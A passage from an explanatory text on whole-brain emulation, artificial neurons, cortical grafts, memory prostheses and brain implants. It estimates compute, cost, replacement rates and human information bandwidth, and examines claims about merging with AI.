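The team had no connectome, so they guessed the wiring from scans of one author's brain. They divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each, and used MRI to estimate how likely any two blocks were to be connected. The scans cannot show which way a connection runs. Within each block, the team connected neurons at random or according to a standard pattern for the cortex. The model has less than a third of the 170 trillion synapses assumed above and does not include transmission delays or learning.

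The researchers adjusted the synaptic strengths until the model's activity matched functional MRI recordings of the same author at rest, with a correlation of 0.93. This mainly shows that the fitting worked. In a harder test, the author rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The researchers fed activity from the recordings into the model's visual area and let it spread. The model's activity then had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real brain's, and ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with the author's ratings. The model therefore carries some information from one region to another realistically. But the information about each picture came from the author's own brain activity, and a match between averages over millions of neurons is almost no evidence that individual neurons behave correctly.

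The run is more informative as a test of hardware, because it shows that thousands of processors can exchange the spikes of 86 billion neurons, though at a small fraction of real-time speed. The number of neurons on each processor depended mainly on its memory, and Lu and colleagues say that memory and communication speeds were among the reasons they could not include more synapses. They also used time steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as those in the calculation above. Still, progress has been considerable. An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum on Japan's K supercomputer, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, ran 578 times slower than real time.

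### Running faster than a brain

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the Fudan platform, reports that no existing technology could run a realistically structured model of nearly the whole brain faster than real time. Part of the reason is that each step of a simulation depends on the last, so the steps have to be calculated in order. People often imagine that an uploaded mind could think thousands of times faster than a living one, but that would require overcoming this limit.

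At real speed, a step of 0.1 milliseconds leaves 100 microseconds for all the arithmetic and communication. Spread over 20,000 chips, the 86 billion neurons come to 4.3 million per chip. An H100 that stores numbers at half the usual precision performs about 130 trillion operations a second, so it would need

$$\frac{4.3\times10^{6}\times 345}{1.3\times10^{14}} \approx 11\ \text{microseconds}$$

to update its neurons. At five times real speed, the whole step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for sending spikes to other chips. At ten times real speed, there isn't enough time even for the neurons.

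Adding chips would leave each with fewer neurons to update, but messages would still have to travel between chips. At a hundred times real speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a round trip through a fast network. Software can reduce these delays by bundling many spikes into one message, as a 2007 simulation on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer did. In the brain, signals between distant neurons also take a millisecond or more to arrive, so the chips may not need to exchange them at every step. Running at a few times real speed therefore looks possible with this kind of hardware, but a thousand times would probably need very different machines.

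### What the brain's own work requires

Discussions of AI often cite a much lower figure for the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. The detailed emulation's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ is about 14,000 times the 10¹⁵ figure, which 15 H100s could supply at their general-purpose speed.

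The two figures measure different things. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, including any that contribute nothing to the task, while Carlsmith estimates how much computing is enough to get the same results by any method. Similarly, a program that models every transistor in a pocket calculator needs far more operations than one that just adds the numbers.

One of Carlsmith's arguments rests on Landauer's principle, a law of physics by which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This suggests a ceiling on the computing that the brain itself does, although Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight. The roadmap's figure of 10²⁵ operations for cell chemistry is far above that ceiling, which is possible because a computer may need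 many operations to calculate what a molecule does simply by obeying physics.

Carlsmith calls his calculations back-of-the-envelope and warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates. He also assumes that memory and communication are no obstacle, and leaves open how hard the software would be to create. We therefore cannot use his figure to predict when AI will match people, but it does suggest that AI built by other means could match the brain's abilities with far less hardware than an emulation would need.

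### The cost of an hour

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. This assumes that the emulation runs at real speed, that 20,000 chips are enough, and that five compartments per neuron capture everything that matters. At 1/120 of real speed, the speed of the slowest Fudan run, the same chips would cost $4.8 million per hour the emulated person experienced. These figures exclude the scan and the work of fitting the model, which Zanichelli and colleagues could not estimate reliably. A simulated body and surroundings would add little, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment needs several hundred trillion operations a second, which a handful of chips could handle.

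If each emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips, the original Colossus could already have run five. A larger site with a gigawatt of power could run about 670,000 chips, or 33 emulations, if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. Each emulation would draw 30 megawatts, 1.5 million times as much as the brain it copied.

Better hardware should lower the price, but forecasts of how quickly have been unreliable. Sandberg and Bostrom extended the trend in supercomputer prices and calculated that a million dollars might buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019. Their more cautious projection, based on ordinary computers, was 2042. At the prices Carlsmith quoted in 2020, a million dollars bought about 10¹⁶ operations a second.

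## Replacing brain tissue piece by piece

An emulation of a human brain in a data centre might draw 30 megawatts. Artificial neurons inside a living person's head would have to do the same job on roughly the 20 watts the brain uses, and fit in little more than a litre. Surgeons could instead replace old tissue with new living tissue, which runs on sugar from the blood. Engineers have built single artificial neurons, and researchers have grafted human neurons into animals, but nobody has replaced a working neuron in a living brain with an artificial one.

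### What an artificial neuron would have to do

Dividing the brain's 20 watts among its 86 billion neurons gives each one about 0.23 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) to power its synapses as well as its spikes. Artificial neurons could use a little more than this, but the blood has to carry their heat away, and a few degrees of warming damages brain tissue.

An artificial neuron would have to receive signals at a thousand or more synapses, and at about ten thousand in the cortex. At most of these synapses, it would have to detect a chemical, distinguish transmitters that excite from those that inhibit, and weight each signal by the strength of the synapse. It would then have to combine the inputs, determine when to fire, and release the right transmitter at each of its outgoing synapses within about a millisecond. It would also need a supply of transmitters, which living neurons make and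 recycle themselves. Its synapses would have to change with use, by rules that nobody fully knows, and its firing would have to shift when neuromodulators such as dopamine arrive.

Space is just as tight. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds about 16,000 neurons, which leaves each one an average volume equal to a cube 40 micrometres on a side, shared with glia, blood vessels and passing axons. A neuron's dendrites spread over hundreds of micrometres and its axon can run for many centimetres, so a chip in place of the cell body would need thousands of extremely thin fibres to reach the same cells. Radio could replace the long fibres, as in one of Chalmers's variants, but each synapse with a living cell would still need something to detect or release neurotransmitters.

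### The devices so far

Many artificial neurons are meant for computers, including one described in USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function*. Sarkar, Lieberth and colleagues (2022) point out in *An organic artificial spiking neuron for in situ neuromorphic sensing and biointerfacing* that most artificial neurons cannot operate in biological surroundings. A few groups have tried to build ones that can.

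The most careful attempt to copy particular cells, *Optimal solid state neurons* (Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues, 2019), used a silicon circuit with an electronic counterpart for each type of ion channel. The researchers fitted the circuit to rat neurons from the hippocampus and from a brainstem area that controls breathing. They injected a varying current into a living cell, recorded its voltage for about a second, and used software to find the channel settings that best reproduced the recording. With those settings, they predicted the cells' responses to 60 other currents in total and reported 94 to 97 percent agreement.

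That percentage overstates the match. It compares the typical voltage error with the full range of the voltage swings, so a model that predicts the quiet stretches correctly can score well even if it mistimes the spikes. The team separately scored whether the predicted and real spikes coincided. In the examples given, those scores were 29 and 43 percent for the hippocampal cell, and 71 and 56 percent for the breathing cell. They matter more because other neurons receive the spikes. No model could reach 100 percent, because a living neuron does not respond identically to the same current twice. The comparisons also used a computer simulation of the circuit's equations rather than a physical chip, though the team had first checked that a simpler chip closely followed its own equations.

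The breathing-cell circuit used 139 nanowatts when it fired 240 times a second, or 579 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike. If the circuit drew nothing between spikes, it would use about 0.6 nanowatts at one spike a second, which is less than three times the budget. However, analogue circuits like this one draw some power all the time. The circuit also has no synapses, and its only input is a current, like one injected through an electrode in the cell body.

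*Organic electrochemical neurons and synapses with ion mediated spiking* argues for using soft plastics that conduct ions as well as electrons, because silicon is rigid and tissue tolerates it poorly. Harikesh, Yang and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden built an artificial neuron from such plastics, with transistors that imitate sodium and potassium channels (*Ion-tunable antiambipolarity in mixed ion–electron conducting polymers enables biorealistic organic electrochemical neurons*, 2023). It can fire up to about 100 times a second, and the neurotransmitter GABA stops it from firing, as it does in the brain. The team connected the device through an amplifier to a cuff electrode around a mouse's vagus nerve. When they raised the salt concentration at the device, it began to fire, and the mouse's heart rate fell by 4.5 percent. A cuff stimulates many nerve fibres together, so this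 shows that the device can drive a nerve but not that it can replace a single cell.

The same laboratory later reduced the design to one transistor. *Single-transistor organic electrochemical neurons* (Ji, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that reproduces 17 features of neural firing and covers as little as 177 square micrometres. The researchers calculate that these devices could be packed five times as densely as neurons in the human cortex. But each has only three terminals, and the calculation leaves no room for thousands of connections per neuron. The same kind of transistor can also act as a synapse that changes strength with the timing of pulses. Even if each synapse took up no more area than the smallest of these artificial neurons, ten thousand would cover 1.8 square millimetres. Fitting them into a cube 40 micrometres wide would take about 1,100 layers, each less than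 40 nanometres thick, but the transistor's channel alone is 650 nanometres deep.

Ji and colleagues linked two of their artificial neurons through an artificial synapse, with laboratory instruments relaying the signals between them. Most of their tests used a strong ammonium bromide solution that no brain could tolerate, and they suggest keeping the neuron's own liquid separate from the fluid it senses.

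The lowest-power artificial neuron comes from engineers at UMass Amherst, who announced it in 2025. It uses protein nanowires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens* in a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Fu, Liu and colleagues had shown in *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (2020) that the proteins let memristors switch at 40 to 100 millivolts, about the size of a real neuron's spike, while earlier ones needed 200 to 2,000. The news site Refractor puts the newer device at about 60 millivolts and 1.7 nanoamperes, or about 0.1 nanowatts. That is within the budget, but it covers only the memristor and none of the synapses. The UMass team connected the neuron to human heart cells in a dish.

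| Device | Voltage | Energy or power | 86 billion at one spike a second | Connections | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon circuit, 2019 | 0 to 1.8 V | 579 picojoules per spike | 50 watts | One current input, no synapses | Compared with recordings from rat cells |
| Organic circuit, 2023 | Spikes peak at about 0.34 V | 175 nanojoules per spike | 15,000 watts | One current input, plus chemical sensing | Nerve of a living mouse |
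| Single organic transistor, 2025 | About 0.4 V | 4.7 nanojoules per spike | 400 watts | Three terminals | Rat neurons grown on its surface |
| Protein-nanowire neuron, 2025 | 0.06 to 0.1 V | 0.1 nanowatts | 9 watts | Two terminals on the memristor | Human heart cells in a dish |

The totals for 86 billion devices are optimistic because they leave out any power the first three use between spikes and all the power the synapses use. Nobody has tested any of these devices in a person.

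In April 2026, Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* described an artificial neuron printed on flexible plastic with inks of graphene and molybdenum disulfide. Mark Hersam, who co-led the work, said that earlier organic devices had spiked too slowly for living neurons and metal-oxide devices too fast. His colleagues applied the new device's spikes to slices of mouse cerebellum and reliably triggered activity in the cells. According to Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, the mouse neurons fired at the device's pace. However, signals passed only from the device to the tissue, and a replacement neuron would also have to receive signals from the tissue.

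Chemical signalling has advanced least. *Stanford researchers develop artificial synapse that works with living cells* (Stanford University, 2020) describes a device whose conductance changes when neuron-like cells release dopamine onto it. In 2022 Wang and colleagues made an artificial neuron that detects dopamine and releases it from a heat-sensitive gel, and used it to exchange dopamine with rat cells in a dish. Replacing a cortical neuron would require thousands of such contacts, most of them using transmitters other than dopamine.

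### Putting one in place

Even a device that met every requirement would first have to reach its cell. The fluid-filled gaps between brain cells are mostly about 40 to 60 nanometres wide, so anything larger has to push the cells apart or cut through them.

It would then have to learn what the cell does. Abu-Hassan's team needed only about a second of recording, but they worked on slices of tissue, used an electrode on each cell, and chose currents that would drive the cell through much of its range. A device in a living brain would have to learn from whatever signals arrived at thousands of synapses, some of which are rarely active. It might first run beside the cell without sending any output, predicting each spike, and take over only when its predictions were good enough.

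Removing the old neuron can harm its neighbours. A dying neuron can release glutamate, which overexcites the cells around it, and glia respond to injury with inflammation and scarring. Neurons that lose some of their inputs also often become more sensitive to the rest. A device that perfectly matched the old neuron before the operation might therefore need retuning afterwards.

The first artificial neurons would be the hardest to connect, because they would connect only to living cells, which communicate by chemicals. Artificial neurons could signal to each other electrically, so replacing a whole block of tissue would limit the chemical synapses to its connections with the rest of the brain. But engineers would need to know all the wiring inside the block and the strength of each synapse. An implant that restores a whole function, such as hearing, avoids this work because it does not copy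 the cells it replaces.

The remaining living neurons could also hide faults in the artificial ones. If every artificial neuron fired slightly too readily, the living neurons might reduce their own activity and keep the brain stable. As replacement went on, fewer living neurons would be left to compensate. A person's good health with half their neurons replaced would therefore be weak evidence that the other half could be replaced safely.

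### How long it would take

Replacing one neuron a second, without a break, would take

$$\frac{8.6\times10^{10}\ \text{neurons}}{3.16\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds a year}} \approx 2{,}700\ \text{years}.$$

This would barely keep up with ageing. Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated in 1997 that the neocortex alone loses about 85,000 neurons a day in adult life, or roughly one a second.

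Finishing in 20 years would require 136 replacements a second. The replacements would have to overlap, because each device needs time to learn its cell's behaviour. About 12 million would have to be in progress at any moment if each took a day, and about 350 million if each took a month.

The devices would also wear out. If a project installs $r$ devices a year and each works for $L$ years on average, the number of working devices can never exceed $rL$. At 136 a second and an average life of ten years, the limit is 43 billion, so the project would stall with half the brain replaced. Devices that lasted 50 years would avoid this, but keeping a full set working would still require 54 replacements a second for as long as the person lived.

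Surgeons could not work at these rates, so proposals for replacing single cells rely on robots that nobody has built. Moravec's robot surgeon would have to measure each cell without disturbing it and immediately build an accurate model from the measurements. It would also work inwards from the brain's surface, where the cortex's arteries enter, so it would have to keep blood flowing to the tissue underneath after removing the layers above it.

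The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), imagined billions of robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries. In a 2024 sequel, he still expected such robots to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s. Capillaries are a sensible route because they pass close to nearly every neuron, but a robot the size of a blood cell, about 7 micrometres wide, is more than a hundred times too wide for the gaps between brain cells. It might sense some activity through the wall of the vessel, but to replace a neuron it would have to leave the vessel without causing a bleed. Kurzweil bases his dates on the assumption that miniaturisation will continue at an exponential rate until it solves these problems, not on progress with a working prototype.

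### Growing new cortex

Living tissue already meets most of the requirements for an artificial neuron. It makes its own synapses and transmitters, changes with use, and needs no power supply beyond the blood. The biologist Jean Hébert, who wrote *Replacing Aging* (2020), wants to use it to renew the neocortex in stages. Surgeons would replace a small piece with young tissue, wait for the new tissue to take on brain functions, and then replace another.

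Hébert now manages a programme on the underlying technique at the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency. In *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT)* (2025), ARPA-H invited teams to develop grafts for people with lasting brain damage from strokes, injuries and disease. It ruled out proposals with any aim other than restoring natural function, so the programme does not aim to renew healthy brains. Grafts that worked would still provide the main thing Hébert's plan needs.

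The teams are to turn adult skin or blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into the precursors of all the cell types in the neocortex. They will then assemble these precursors into tissue like that of a brain early in development. A graft might start out one millimetre across and a fifth of a millimetre thick, and grow to up to a cubic centimetre. Blood vessels have to reach the graft within two days.

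Grafted human neurons can connect to a rat's brain. In 2022 Revah and colleagues at Stanford transplanted human cortical organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, into the brains of newborn rats. The human neurons grew much larger than they do in a dish, and some fired when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also gave the human cells light-sensitive channels and rewarded the rats with water when light activated the cells. The rats learned to seek water when the cells were activated, so activity in the graft could influence behaviour.

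Those rats were newborns whose brains were still forming connections, and they lacked the immune cells that would have rejected human tissue. In a test closer to the medical problem, Jgamadze and colleagues (2023) grafted organoids into the damaged visual cortex of adult rats. Three months later, some of the human neurons responded to what the rats saw. Neither experiment showed that the graft restored a lost ability. ARPA-H concluded in its 2025 call that no cortical graft had yet done so, although many had connected with the host brain.

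The programme's final test is designed to show whether the graft itself helps restore the lost ability. Researchers train large animals on a task until they are more than 90 percent accurate, then damage the area of cortex it depends on, so that the animals lose over 80 percent of the ability. After the graft matures, they retrain the animals, which should regain more than 70 percent of their earlier accuracy and clearly outperform animals without a graft. Finally, the researchers temporarily silence more than half of the graft's neurons. If performance drops and then recovers, the graft was contributing to it, and the animals hadn't simply learned to manage with the rest of their brains.

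The company Sophrosyne Biosciences leads the team doing this work, according to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*. The five-year programme should end with a product ready for human trials. Full proposals were not due until September 2025, so trials are unlikely before late 2030. A newer ARPA-H project aims to extend grafts to any part of the brain. Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026) dates its launch to June 2026 and says it will use non-human fetal tissue. The project's modest targets require grafts to gain a blood supply within 48 hours and survive for at least 21 days, according to *ARPA-H’s BRAINS Initiative to Advance Functional Brain Tissue Repair*, a guide for applicants by the consultancy EverGlade.

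Renewing a whole neocortex would take far more than one successful graft. It contains very roughly 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter, or 500 grafts of the largest size that ARPA-H mentions. The programme follows a graft's connections for nine months. If surgeons waited that long between grafts, the work would take 375 years. To finish in 20 years, they would need to place 25 a year, perhaps five at a time in widely separated areas. That means 100 operations. If each carried a 1 percent risk of a serious complication, the chance of at least one would be

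$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\ \text{percent}.$$

The patient would still have an old cerebellum, hippocampus and brainstem, and with them most of their original neurons.

### What new tissue would not remember

Hébert's plan depends on functions moving out of old tissue before surgeons remove it. The best evidence that they can comes from low-grade gliomas, which are slow-growing brain tumours. People with such a tumour in an area that usually supports speech often speak almost normally, whereas a stroke that destroys the same area can leave someone unable to speak. Michel Desmurget, François Bonnetblanc and Hugues Duffau reviewed this contrast in 2007, along with experiments in which removing part of an animal's brain in stages did less harm than removing it all at once.

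*ARPA-H Launches Program to Develop Replacement Brain Tissue*, a post on the life-extension advocacy blog Fight Aging!, infers that the information stored in at least some parts of the brain can move, and that new tissue could in principle become useful over time. The second claim is reasonable, but the first goes further than the tumour evidence, which concerns speech. People practise speech every day, so other areas can gradually relearn it as the tumour grows. People don't rehearse most of their memories in this way, and an event that someone last thought about ten years ago might disappear with the tissue that stored it.

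The tumour cases also differ from the plan because functions move to mature tissue that is already connected to the rest of the brain. Some working neurons can also survive inside the tumour, so part of the function may never have moved. Recovery is much poorer when damage cuts the long fibres between brain areas, and a graft would have to regrow some of these fibres.

New tissue starts without the synaptic strengths that the old tissue acquired through experience. ARPA-H calls it "untrained". An ideal artificial neuron would copy the synapses of the neuron it replaced and so keep whatever memory they held. A graft doesn't copy them, so surgeons don't have to measure each cell, but the new tissue has to learn from the rest of the brain.

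A simple model shows how well that teaching would have to work. Suppose a memory is spread evenly over the cortex, surgeons replace the cortex in many small steps, and each graft acquires a fraction $q$ of the average strength that the memory has at that point. Once they have replaced everything, the fraction of the memory that remains is

$$M=\frac{1-(1-q)e^{q}}{q}.$$

About 84 percent of the memory survives if $q$ is 0.9, and 35 percent if $q$ is 0.5. If the grafts learn nothing, none of it survives. Real memories are spread less evenly than this, and some depend on the hippocampus, which the plan leaves in place. Nobody has measured $q$ for any memory, but it is probably higher for memories a person recalls often.

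Researchers could test whether new tissue can take over a memory from old tissue by training an animal, replacing the relevant cortex in stages without letting the animal practise, and then checking what it remembers. In ARPA-H's experiments, researchers damage the cortex, which makes the animals lose the skill, and then retrain them. The animals' recovery will therefore show whether new tissue can learn, but not whether it can take over an existing memory.

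## Brain implants and the idea of merging with AI

The cochlear implant has helped more people than any other neural implant. It has at most about two dozen electrodes and does not copy any neurons. More than a million people have received one, and many can now follow speech they could not hear before. Most other implants also carry signals into or out of the brain, across a gap left by injury or disease. An experimental memory prosthesis goes further, because it is designed to do some of the processing that brain tissue does. Merging with AI would be more ambitious still, because the implant would have to add abilities the brain never had.

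### Hearing, sight and speech

In a healthy ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn sound into signals in some 30,000 nerve fibres. Many deaf people have lost the hair cells but kept the fibres. A cochlear implant splits sound into frequency bands and sends pulses to electrodes at the places in the inner ear that normally respond to those frequencies. In 1991 Blake Wilson and colleagues tried sending pulses to one electrode at a time, so that the electrodes' electric fields would not interfere with each other. All seven experienced users tested recognised much more speech this way than with their usual processor. Implant users still struggle with music and noisy rooms, and adults often need months of practice.

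The PRIMA implant is for people whose age-related macular degeneration has killed the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina. It consists of a chip under the retina, a pocket processor and a pair of glasses, according to Retinal Physician's *Implant Restores Central Vision in GA*. The glasses project a near-infrared image onto the chip, whose 378 pixels turn the light into currents that stimulate the surviving cells.

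Holz, Le Mer and colleagues implanted the chip in 38 people in a trial published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025, *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*. A year later, 26 of the 32 people they tested could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart with the glasses than they could before surgery. The trial had no control group, and the glasses can also magnify the image, so the result doesn't measure the sharpness of the implant alone. Half of the participants had a serious adverse event, though most of these events came soon after surgery and resolved within two months.

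Speech implants work in the other direction, turning brain signals into words. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the brain of a man whose motor neurone disease had made him very hard to understand. When he tried to speak, a neural network estimated which speech sounds he was attempting, and language models chose the most likely words. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about 97.5 percent of his words right over eight months. He held conversations at about 32 words a minute. In 2025 the same group turned his brain signals directly into a voice with a delay of about a fortieth of a second. The voice was faster than the text but much less accurate, and listeners understood roughly 60 percent of the words.

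Also in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that four people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. Their system could sometimes pick up inner speech that a participant had not meant to share, such as silent counting. One remedy was to require the person to think a password before the system would decode anything. Neuralink has since begun its own speech trial. It also reported in January 2026 that participants had typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements.

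All these devices rely on living tissue for most of the processing. PRIMA does the job of light-detecting cells, but the rest of the retina and the brain still interpret the image. A speech decoder needs sophisticated software to work out what someone is trying to say, but the person's brain still produces the message.

### A prosthesis for memory

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps to form new memories. One of its regions, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1, which passes its own output to other parts of the brain. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and colleagues have developed a device that predicts what CA1 should be doing from the activity of CA3. It works in three steps:

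1. Electrodes record spikes in both regions while the person or animal does a memory task.
2. Software fits a model that predicts the CA1 spikes from the CA3 spikes, using trials in which the subject remembered correctly.
3. In later trials, the model receives live activity from CA3, and a stimulator delivers the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses.

Ordinary deep brain stimulation typically delivers a fixed, repetitive pattern of pulses (*Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*).

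For each output neuron, the model adds three quantities and registers a spike at time $t$ if the total reaches a threshold:

$$u(t)+a(t)+\varepsilon(t)\ge\theta.$$

Here $a(t)$ is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes and $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise. The remaining quantity, $u(t)$, is the effect of the input neurons. In a common form of the model it is

$$u(t)=k_0+\sum_n\sum_{\tau}k^{(1)}_n(\tau)\,x_n(t-\tau)+\sum_n\sum_{\tau_1,\tau_2}k^{(2)}_n(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,x_n(t-\tau_1)\,x_n(t-\tau_2),$$

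where $x_n(t)$ is 1 if input neuron $n$ spikes at that moment and 0 otherwise. The first sum gives each past spike an influence that depends on how long ago it happened. The second lets a pair of spikes have more or less effect than the two would have separately. Fitting the model means finding the values of $k$. Nothing in it represents synapses or ion channels, so it is a simulation of CA1 and not an emulation.

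The strongest evidence that such a device can take over a computation comes from rats. Berger's group chemically disrupted the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats that had learned a memory task. The rats succeeded less than 50 percent of the time without the device and more than 90 percent with it, according to a 2019 review, *Memory Prosthesis*. However, the rats only had to remember which of two levers they had pressed, a single bit of information, so the device could have succeeded by producing just two recognisable patterns.

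Hampson, Song and colleagues published the first human trial in 2018. It involved eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Stimulation with the model's patterns improved their memory for images by about 35 percent. Random pulses of the same strength and frequency did worse, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, so the pattern itself seems to have contributed to the improvement.

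Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested whether a fixed pattern of stimulation could help people remember a particular kind of content. They recorded brain activity in 14 patients looking at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and derived a pattern for each category in each patient. They then stimulated the patient with the matching pattern for four seconds when a new picture appeared, and later tested whether the patient recognised it. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. The researchers acknowledge that their patterns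 were not accurate enough to help consistently.

In both human trials the patients still had a working CA1, so the pulses may have strengthened what the tissue was already doing. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* argues that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output, because disease can eventually destroy the networks that stimulation relies on. Replacing it completely would be far harder, because CA1 has more than ten million neurons on each side, the electrodes record a few dozen at most, and the method needs recordings from a region that still works. A 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory devices "still largely exploratory".

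The prosthesis offers a possible shortcut to gradual replacement, because engineers would not have to copy every cell in a region if they had a good enough model of its inputs and outputs. But a model fitted to a few tasks would probably lose whatever else the region's synapses had stored.

### The devices in people

Several companies are developing implants for people with paralysis or blindness. Their devices differ greatly in how much tissue they disturb.

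| Company | Electrodes | Position | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 1,024 | Threads inside the cortex | 21 by January 2026 |
| Synchron | 16 | A vein beside the motor cortex | 10 by 2025 |
| Paradromics | 421 | Inside the cortex | One brief test during surgery in 2025; US regulators approved a long-term trial that November |
| Precision Neuroscience | 1,024 | A film on the surface of the cortex | Several dozen by 2025, all temporary |
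| Science Corporation | 378 pixels | Under the retina | 38 in the main PRIMA trial |

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, wants to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. When it announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, it said it would try to connect to neurons using specially designed molecules and ultrasound. It described this as long-term research and had no product to show.

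Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. Within weeks, most of its threads had pulled back from his brain, and press reports put the share at about 85 percent. Neuralink restored his control of a cursor by changing the software. It then changed the procedure, and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company also reports no serious adverse events caused by the device. If that is correct, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent, because with 21 people there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none:

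$$(1-0.13)^{21}\approx 0.05.$$

A healthy person would want much stronger evidence of safety than this before having brain surgery.

Even an electrode that stays in place causes some damage. Glia wrap it in scar tissue, nearby neurons may die, and the signal often weakens over months or years. Some older arrays have worked for more than five years, but someone who merged with AI at thirty would need an implant that lasted decades. They would also depend on the manufacturer. Zheng and Meister point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that the main companies behind earlier retinal implants have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

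Neuralink plans to grow quickly. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, it aimed to start high-volume production in 2026 and to adopt an almost entirely automated surgery in which the implant's threads pass through the membrane covering the brain. In July 2026, the company showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair by thought. *420亿估值背后* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, says this demonstrates feasibility, but that wide medical use still needs fuller evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness.

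### The case for merging

People in Silicon Valley call the joining of human and artificial intelligence the Merge, according to *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's account of Neuralink. Musk argues that it would solve a "bandwidth problem" between people and computers: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." He hopes an implant with a fast enough connection would let people live in symbiosis with AI. Kurzweil expects the connection to add capacity as well, by linking the neocortex to artificial neurons in remote computers.

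Altman made a different argument in a 2017 essay. He thought humans and a more intelligent species would come into conflict if both wanted to be dominant, and that merging was probably the best outcome because it would put them on one team. He wrote that the merge might take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. His argument depends on humans and AI having shared interests, and a faster connection between them would not create those.

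Musk's argument depends on the testable assumption that people think much faster than they can speak or type, and that a direct connection would therefore let them express much more of their thought.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

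$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}}\times5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

Slow fingers might explain this figure, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information without moving much. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and the champion at memorising binary digits about 5. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

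*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces the idea of a roughly constant human information rate to 1952, when Hick found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options. This means each extra bit of choice takes about the same extra time.

Ten bits a second is a round number, and the estimates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 to 50. Some of that range comes from differences in method. They give 13 bits a second for listening to English, based on one bit per character, but 39 for speech, from a study that measured it differently. The exact figure hardly affects Musk's argument, because even 50 bits a second is far slower than any modern data connection.

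On the same one-bit-per-character measure, the best implants are already within reach of ordinary typing:

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, implant | 18 | 1.5 |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Attempted speech, implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Very good typist | 120 | 10 |
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

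These speeds are life-changing for someone who can't speak or move, but an implant that matched ordinary speech would offer a healthy person little that a microphone does not. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant.

Neuralink's figures for cursor control look better, but they measure something else. The company says that able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second on its test, and that several participants have reached this range. Such tests commonly use the formula

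$$B=\frac{\log_2(N-1)\,(C-W)}{t},$$

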